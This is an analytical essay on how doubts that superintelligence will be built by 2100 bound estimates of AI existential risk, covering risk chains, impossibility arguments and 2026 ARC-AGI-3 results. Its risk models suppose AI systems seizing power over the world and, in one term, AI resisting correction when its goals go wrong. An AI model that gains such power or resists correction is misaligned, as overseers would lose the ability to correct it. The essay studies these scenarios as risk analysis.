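# Doubts that superintelligence can be built this century, and their effect on estimates of AI existential risk

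## The steps from today's AI to superintelligence and to an estimate of risk

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best people and organisations in nearly every cognitive domain. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Other researchers think that nobody will build it this century, and a few think that nobody ever could. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), most people who estimate the danger that AI poses to humanity agree that most of it comes from superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will exist therefore has a reason to give a low estimate. Working out how far such doubts explain the low estimates people actually give takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

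### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary widely, however. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some people think current commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, while others deny that anyone can reach it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, requires only that AI match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Such differences can move a forecast by decades, so a predicted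 date for AGI means little without a definition.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, covers any mind that performs far better than people in almost every field that matters to them. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set a harder test. Their system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. A reader could consistently think that AI is likely to meet Bostrom's definition by 2100 but unlikely to pass the DeepMind test by then.

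An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The boundaries of this definition also vary. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) include near-extinction and a loss of all meaningful human choice, but exclude a future in which AI systems hold political control and people still run their own lives. Surveys often ask instead about a "catastrophe" that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Estimates of the two risks are not interchangeable, because humanity could recover from such a catastrophe and could also permanently lose its prospects without mass death.

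A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, stated as a probability. Two well-informed people can hold different credences on the same evidence. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened.

### The assumed path

The usual argument for danger runs through seven claims:

1. Minds far more capable than people's are possible in machines.
2. Some method, present or future, reaches AGI.
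3. Chips, electricity, data and money suffice to carry that method out.
4. AI takes over AI research and speeds it up.
5. The abilities of AI systems go on rising until they far exceed people's.
6. Those abilities give power over the world.
7. The systems do lasting harm that people fail to prevent.

The chain could be divided into more or fewer than seven steps. Cappelen and colleagues use two premises (AI systems will become extremely powerful; if they do, they will destroy humanity), and Growiec and Prettner use four junctions in a decision tree. A finer division makes it easier to see where two people disagree. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) sort expert opinion by which steps people accept. Adherents of what they call the extinction doctrine accept the whole chain. Adherents of the dominance doctrine accept nearly all of it, including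 automated research and overwhelming power, but expect the builders to keep control of their systems. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the international order, and they typically expect slower progress.

Some steps matter less than their place in the list suggests. One is the claim that AI will speed up its own improvement, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. The fastest forecasts rely on it, but Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power for the same kind of system, a new technical paradigm, and large groups of AI agents that together achieve what no single agent could. Rejecting runaway self-improvement therefore casts doubt on how quickly superintelligence would arrive, but a skeptic who doubts that it will arrive at all must also show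 that these other routes fail.

The last two links also rest on assumptions. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit any system. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument for harm also assumes that great intelligence does not bring benevolence. Bostrom defends this assumption as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A Kantian tradition in ethics holds the opposite, that more rational beings would better understand what is moral and act on it.

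### From the chain to a number

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A longer chain works the same way, and the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this rule does not require the steps to be independent. Applying it does take discipline, because to judge whether AI systems would gain power over the world, one has to start from an imagined world that already contains systems far more capable than people.

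Write S for "superintelligence exists by 2100" and E for "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100". Then

P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S).

The first product is the risk from superintelligence. No probability exceeds 1, so this product cannot exceed P(S). Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 1% chance of being built this century should therefore put the risk from it at 1% at most, even if they are certain it would be fatal.

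If someone puts the probability of superintelligence at 90% and the total risk at only 0.1%, they must put the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence at no more than 0.1 divided by 90, or about one in 900. A single later step could be that unlikely, for instance if engineers are almost certain to give the systems harmless goals, or there could be three steps in a row with a probability of about 10% each.

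| Credence in superintelligence by 2100 | Chance of catastrophe, given superintelligence | Risk through superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

The people in the two middle rows would give the same answer to a survey question about risk while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Evidence that superintelligence is on its way would raise the estimate of the person with the 1% credence towards 9%, but would barely change the other person's. The separate credences are therefore needed to explain why a total is low.

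Growiec and Prettner calculate the risk with a tree of four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance of "transformative AI", which does every economically valuable task better than people. The others are the chances that such AI takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if its goals were good at first, it resists correction when they later go wrong (p₄). The risk is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. In a scenario that they label "Nothing Ever Changes", p₁ is 20% and the other three are 10% each, which gives a risk of 0.38%. If transformative AI were certain, the risk would be 1.9%. Doubt about the technology therefore lowers this estimate by a factor of five, and doubt about what happens afterwards lowers it by a factor of more than fifty. The two economists chose these inputs as illustrations, and they know of no study that has asked experts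 for the four probabilities separately.

Cappelen and colleagues work backward from a limit on total risk to the chance of survival it requires. Someone who sees an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, whether because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research, must still give humanity at least a 75% chance of surviving such AI if it comes, in order to keep their estimate of the total risk under 5%.

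The 1% ceiling leaves out the second product in the equation, the risk without superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a world in which millions of AI systems at roughly human level run much of the economy and many weapons, and their sheer number brings them into conflict with people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive takeover with an accumulative path, on which smaller harms wear down economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Sarma and colleagues add that AI could become dangerous in biology or computer attacks before it meets any definition of AGI. A person can therefore be almost sure that superintelligence will not arrive and still put the total risk above 1%.

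### Two things that people call a bottleneck

In arguments about AI, the word "bottleneck" is often used in two senses. Some people mean the condition whose low probability does most to keep the overall probability low, which is more clearly called the "limiting condition". In the ordinary sense, a bottleneck is an input or step that limits the pace of a whole process, however fast the rest becomes. Scarce electricity, for example, delays superintelligence, but it lowers the risk by 2100 only to the extent that the delay runs past 2100 or gives people time to prepare.

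Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. This combines yearly growth of about 1.5 times in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times in spending, and three times in algorithmic efficiency. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow at least fourfold a year, and the same gain would take about 17 years. Algorithms might also improve more slowly with less money for experiments, which would lengthen the delay. But a delay of one or two decades can make a forecast for 2035 badly wrong while barely changing one for 2100.

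The same factor can be both a bottleneck on growth and the limiting condition for risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who keep the high-level decisions for themselves severely slow economic growth. Handing those decisions to AI is also a junction in their risk tree, and without it their model contains no existential risk from AI. If this handover is very improbable, it is the limiting condition.

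### Four doubts

"I don't believe in superintelligence" can mean at least four things, and they have different consequences for the risk by 2100.

The most sweeping doubt is that superintelligence is impossible. Someone who is 95% confident of this can assign at most a 5% probability to superintelligence by any date, so their estimate of the existential risk from it can't exceed 5% either. This doubt also requires the most confidence, because it rules out every method that anyone might ever find.

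The claim that superintelligence won't be built this century caps the risk by 2100, but doesn't limit the risk after that. Comparisons between estimates therefore need to account for their time horizons. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, and note that worries about scarce training data or the limits of larger models may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. Doubts about superintelligence this century can also have political grounds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. A low probability based on such restraint assumes that people take the danger seriously enough to enforce it.

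Someone can doubt that present methods will lead to AGI and still think AGI is likely this century. Sarma and colleagues describe a broad camp of researchers who think that larger versions of today's language models will fall short of AGI, but who still expect AGI within decades. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who belongs to this camp, said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Suppose that someone gives present methods a 10% chance of reaching AGI by 2100, and gives researchers a 60% chance of finding something better in time if those methods fail. The total chance of AGI by 2100 is then 10% plus 60% of the remaining 90%, or 64%. Some sceptics add that present systems cannot invent their own successors either. If they are right, the 60% should be lower because researchers would have to search without AI's help, but they would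 still have more than seventy years to do so.

Doubting only that superintelligence will arrive suddenly does not lower the ceiling on estimates of risk, because slow progress could still produce it well before 2100. Slower progress may change the estimated chance that superintelligence leads to catastrophe, since people would have longer to notice and correct problems. But they might not use that time. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms and governments to hand decisions to AI gradually, even without a sudden leap.

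### What divides the camps

Technical knowledge settles only part of this question. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is fundamentally about history and technological change. They leave aside whether the transformation would be good or bad, and divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but project different trends, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making.

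Three questions separate them. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it there. The second is over what span of time prediction makes sense. Kurzweil extends his trend back to the Big Bang, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years. The third is whether technical progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but believes that successive curves add up to exponential growth. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that the combined curve is probably also S-shaped. Neither man's record settles the question. Modis's 2005 curve showed internet use levelling off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini challenge Kurzweil by citing economists who found that the productivity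 of research may be halving about every 13 years.

Fisher and Severini conclude that such questions are not open to scientific proof, and that the burden of argument falls heavily on the transformationalists. The first claim is too strong for acceleration, because researchers can measure whether AI speeds up research. The second is fair to anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable, but less fair to someone who gives it a substantial probability and may need only steady rather than exponential progress over seven decades. Skeptics carry a burden too if they want to cap the risk at 1%, because they must then be 99% confident that superintelligence will not arrive this century. A strong skeptic who thinks nobody can forecast technology that far ahead has no more basis for that confidence than Kurzweil has for his certainty.

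## Arguments that superintelligence is impossible in principle

The most direct way to justify 99% confidence that superintelligence will not arrive this century would be to prove that nobody can ever build it. Philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists have offered several arguments of this kind, based on logic, the mathematics of complex systems, the theory of computation and the concept of intelligence. Most are arguments against AGI, and they count against superintelligence only if it would need an ability that, according to these arguments, machines cannot have.

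### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. The limit applies to any system S that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a claim and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S could prove G, it would have proved a falsehood, which leads to a contradiction. So S cannot prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true, and there is at least one truth of arithmetic that S cannot prove.

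In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this theorem into an argument about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of S.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
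4. Therefore no such machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine does not help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. In his later version, he assumes that some formal system captures his reasoning and that he knows his reasoning is sound, then derives a contradiction. He concludes that human understanding is not computation and that consciousness must arise from quantum processes in the brain.

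The standard reply is that the third step is too strong. A person can see only that G is true *if* S is consistent. To apply the argument to their own minds, people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people were machines, they would have the same limit. They might also be inconsistent. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them, and Penrose likewise distinguished correctable mistakes from "unassailable" truths. But mathematicians do not always know which is which. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong.

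The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that a formal system equivalent to a human mind would probably be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

Even if Lucas was right, a machine could still outdo the best people in nearly every field, which is all that the definition of superintelligence requires. He thought he had shown that minds are better than machines in one respect, not that they are "uniformly better". Penrose's conclusion would rule out superintelligence on ordinary computers only if the missing quantum ingredient mattered to most intellectual work. Even then, engineers might build devices that use the same physics as the brain.

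### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case on the limits of mathematical modelling. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned in four steps:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. Computer programs implement mathematical models, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
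3. AGI would have to be able to hold a dialogue as people do.
4. Therefore there can be no AGI.

They added that no system had yet come close to human dialogue, a claim that today's chatbots have made much harder to defend. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extends the first premise to the whole brain and the world in which it acts, both of which are complex systems in a technical sense. In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features of such systems, including that their boundaries shift, their parts change function, a supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

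The formal core of the argument is non-ergodicity, another of the seven features. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel cases. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate non-ergodicity with an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But over many rounds a single player will typically see one win for each loss, which multiplies wealth by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round. Almost every player's wealth therefore falls towards zero, even though the average across all players rises.

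Training a machine learning system minimises its average error on a sample of past cases. A low error on the sample supports a prediction about future cases only if both come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from outside any distribution that a machine could have sampled, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in future cases.

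The absence of a guarantee is not proof of failure. The coin game, for example, is non-ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic predicts what happens to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then their argument must rest on something other than non-ergodicity.

Simon asks what it means for people to cope with complex systems. Nobody has a complete and accurate model of a hurricane or a stock market, so if coping requires one, people do not cope either. If rough and often faulty approximations are enough, a machine could use them too, and computer models are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. He also distinguishes two meanings of emulation. Meteorologists can simulate a hurricane with all the typical features, even though it may be impossible to predict exactly when and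 where a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a perfect copy of one person's brain may be out of reach, but AGI only requires a system with human-level intelligence.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith argue only that no *known* type of mathematical model fits complex systems. To show that AGI is impossible, they would also have to show that nobody can invent a type that does. Smith came close to granting this when the book appeared, saying in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. That would make AGI very difficult, but not impossible. In 2026 he and Landgrebe went further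 and wrote that they do not think the human mind can create such mathematics, though they state this as an opinion and do not derive it from a theorem.

One objection is that brains are themselves physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, agree that they are, and grant that a computer could perhaps simulate a brain given the equations and the starting state. But the starting state would cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but it has little force against building a different kind of intelligent system, which is what AI companies are trying to do. Landgrebe and Smith also define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and they hold that the brain has this ability. If so, at least one physical system is intelligent without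 a complete model of its surroundings, and they would need to explain why every artificial system must have one.

### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors start from the opposite assumption. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so that a program with human-like behaviour exists. Their claim is that nobody can find it by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. To show this, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them from a distribution D, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program A, of limited length, that does slightly better than guessing:

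Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

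The paper's result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that this task is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size. For a case of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof links Ingenia's task to another problem. Someone supplies samples from a distribution and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is NP-hard, so most experts believe no fast method can do it in every case. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could decide by running it on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh ones. If those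 experts are right, then, there can be no such learning method.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the theorem's data distribution, D, has two meanings. In the story about Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, while in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Intractability is a worst-case claim, so the proof establishes that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that they all fail on human behaviour.

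Guerzhoy compares this with the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known method solves every case quickly, but a fast method exists when each clause of the formula contains only two terms, because that structure makes the problem easy. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar. He also shows that the steps of the proof would be the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof would then imply that learning those labels is intractable, but neural networks learned to label the photographs years ago. It would even imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

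The theorem's defenders might look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For instance, people can carry out encryption procedures, some of which nobody can learn from inputs and outputs alone. But people usually do such work with pen and paper, and data that included the intermediate steps might make the procedures much easier to learn. Guerzhoy claims only that it remains an open question whether human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and her co-authors inferred from their theorem that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, but that inference has no support without a proof about the actual distribution of human behaviour. Even a repaired theorem would not rule out superintelligence, since a superintelligence could solve problems in ways that look nothing like human behaviour.

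### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Some critics think the concept of superintelligence is itself mistaken. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and is not a single quantity, like loudness, that can go up. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly concludes that if there is no single scale, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

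Kelly is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but it does not follow that superintelligence is impossible. The definition of superintelligence compares machines with people domain by domain, so a system that did far better in nearly all domains would qualify without a combined score. Size also has several dimensions, yet a cargo ship is bigger than a person. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody of such arguments by AI researchers and philosophers dated April 1, promises "seven distinct arguments" that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. A parody is not a refutation, but this one suggests a useful test. An argument against superhuman intelligence is flawed if it would work equally well against superhuman size.

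Kelly's better argument is that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so specialists will outperform a mind that does everything. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines together outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This counts against a single all-purpose program, but much less against a collection of specialised systems that pass work to one another, and most definitions of superintelligence would include such a collection.

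In a 2017 essay, later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the "no free lunch" theorems to support the idea of trade-offs. These theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose that a lamp has been on for ten days in a row, and a learner has to predict the eleventh day. Two possible eleven-day histories fit the observations, one in which the lamp stays on and one in which it goes off. If both count equally, the guess "on" is right half the time, and so is the guess "off". The same holds for every pattern, so a method that learns from experience does no better on average than one that ignores it.

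This result depends on counting every possible history equally. In nearly all of those histories, the past has no bearing on the future, and nobody could learn anything. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the point in terms of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Counting the possible programs shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string. Real photographs, texts and measurements compress far more than that. The problems people care about are therefore a tiny, highly regular subset of all possible problems, and a method that prefers simple patterns can do well across that whole subset. The theorem also applies to human brains, which still learn a wide range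 of subjects.

Hoel knows this and says he does not want to rely on the theorem itself. He proposes a broader principle by analogy with evolution. No organism could survive heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, hunt better than a pack of orcas and also beat every other species in its own niche. He thinks a mind superior at everything is impossible for the same reason. One of his readers replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be a long way from that limit. Hoel later added a note that he now expects AI to match people's general abilities in his lifetime, though he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

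The no free lunch theorem came up again in a public dispute in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, who denies that general intelligence exists, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any finite system but accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The theorem excludes only universal intelligence, a mind that excels at every conceivable problem. LeCun also does not seem to see it as a barrier to superhuman machines. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a later paper uses the theorem to reject common definitions of AGI and proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence as the goal instead.

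### What the existence of brains proves

The main argument on the other side is short, and even some critics of AI alarm accept it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski that goes on to mock the fear of superintelligence, begins by granting these premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter in an extraordinarily complicated arrangement.
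3. No physical law caps intelligence at the human level.

Together they imply that matter can be arranged to think, and that some arrangements may think much better than people do. Idle Words compares intelligence with speed. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have believed that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, although evolution could never have produced one directly.

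Biology gives the third premise some support. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which restricts the size of the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, because for most of history people had to find the food to power it. Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at best, while electronic signals are more than a million times faster. None of these limits applies to a data centre. Kelly notes that nothing physical is infinite and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. There is presumably a maximum, but it would be a strange coincidence if the best brain that natural selection could build within these limits were also the best possible thinking machine.

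These facts do not show how far above people the limit lies. Idle Words says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer. The case for human-level machines is stronger than the case for machines far beyond that level, because only human-level intelligence has a working example.

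The argument also does not show that engineers will succeed by 2100. Van Rooij and her co-authors quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this point: "possible in principle bakes no bread". Birds had always shown that something heavier than air could fly, but people did not build a powered aeroplane until 1903. Natural selection took billions of years to produce human brains, and engineers have no instructions for repeating the result.

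The doubt now often takes a more modest form. In September 2026, Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Cal Newport (2026), a computer scientist, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines, or even knows whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are still many key technical innovations away. The existence argument addresses only one of these three claims, the one about possibility, and it answers that claim fairly well for human-level machines but less well for anything far beyond them. The other two claims are about methods and time. Not knowing whether superintelligence is possible is a poor reason to be nearly certain that it will not happen.

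### How much probability these arguments can remove

Let q be someone's credence that superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their credence that it will exist by 2100 is then

P(S) = (1 − q) × P(S given that superintelligence is possible).

Suppose that this person would put the second factor at 60%.

| Credence that superintelligence is impossible (q) | Credence that it exists by 2100 |
|---|---|
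| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 98.3% | 1% |

To get from 60% to 1% on these grounds alone, the person would have to be more than 98% sure that superintelligence is impossible. Several weak arguments do not justify that much confidence. Four arguments that each have a 5% chance of being right give a q of at most 20%, and about 18.5% if they are independent. Some of them should count for even less, because they could be right without ruling out superintelligence. Someone who gives Lucas and Penrose a 10% chance of being right about minds, and a 20% chance that this would prevent superintelligence, should add only 2 percentage points to q.

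A value of 10% is already generous for q, the probability that superintelligence is impossible in principle, because each of the arguments has a gap at an essential step. A q of 10% lowers every estimate of the risk from superintelligence by a tenth, for example from 9% to 8.1%.

Newport's doubts about methods belong in the second factor, as does any practical version of van Rooij's doubts. Using them to raise q as well would count the same doubts twice.

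## What today's methods are said to lack, and how those predictions have fared

Doubts about today's methods are easier to test than arguments from principle, because they imply that current systems will fail at particular things. Critics most often say that current AI cannot learn from a few examples, keep learning after its training ends, learn from video and the physical world, or produce original ideas and judge them well.

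The critics differ in emphasis. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, cares most about how efficiently a system learns. LeCun thinks that language models know too little about the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since well before ChatGPT that neural networks need too much training data and become unreliable on cases unlike it. Yarrow Bouchard makes all four points on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people expect AGI soon. In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000.

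### Learning from few examples

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional player has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of play. By that estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did. The gap matters because thousands of years of recorded practice don't exist for most skills.

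This comparison leaves out what a player knows before the first game. People already understand maps, walls and enemies, while AlphaStar had to learn all of that from the game. A fairer test is how much *new* experience a system with a broad background needs to learn something unfamiliar. Chollet's tests are designed to measure this. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

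The third test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. At each step, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people take when they first play the game, so blind trial and error earns little even if it eventually succeeds. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

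When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.51%, as sceptics would have expected. Scores then rose quickly (measurements collected by Zeng and colleagues; ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026; Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
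| March | Best frontier model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The competition results of early December put Fable 5.2 slightly higher, at 81.2%.

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with those two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher figure is more informative for forecasting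 what AI can do, since nobody has to run a model without its memory.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is strong evidence against the view that AI cannot master an unfamiliar task from a little experience, at least when the task is a small game with clear rules.

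This is not evidence that such models learn efficiently overall, because a frontier model has already trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes before it plays its first game. Vakde runs a stricter test in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It scores 44% on the first ARC-AGI test but 7% on the second. A larger network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached about 36% on the second test in the 2026 competition, according to Faisal, while the winning entry scored 91%. The gap in total data between models and people is therefore still wide, and its importance depends on whether an AI system ever needs to start from nothing.

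### Learning after training

A language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay fixed after release. Bouchard argues that a system with fixed weights cannot do most jobs, because most jobs keep changing. The example is again AlphaStar, whose win rate levelled off within the top league. Some leading players suspect this happened because the league had only about 200 members per region, so the same people met the program repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. Bouchard would back AlphaStar in a five-game match, but the human in a hundred-game match spread over a month.

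A clear counterexample would be a system that starts a new job badly and is good at it some months later without any retraining by its developer. So far engineers have mostly let the model keep records as a substitute. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, built from an openly available model. Each of its agents tests a hypothesis about a game with a short batch of actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available after the model's working memory has filled up. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, yet the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, within nine hours and on a single graphics card.

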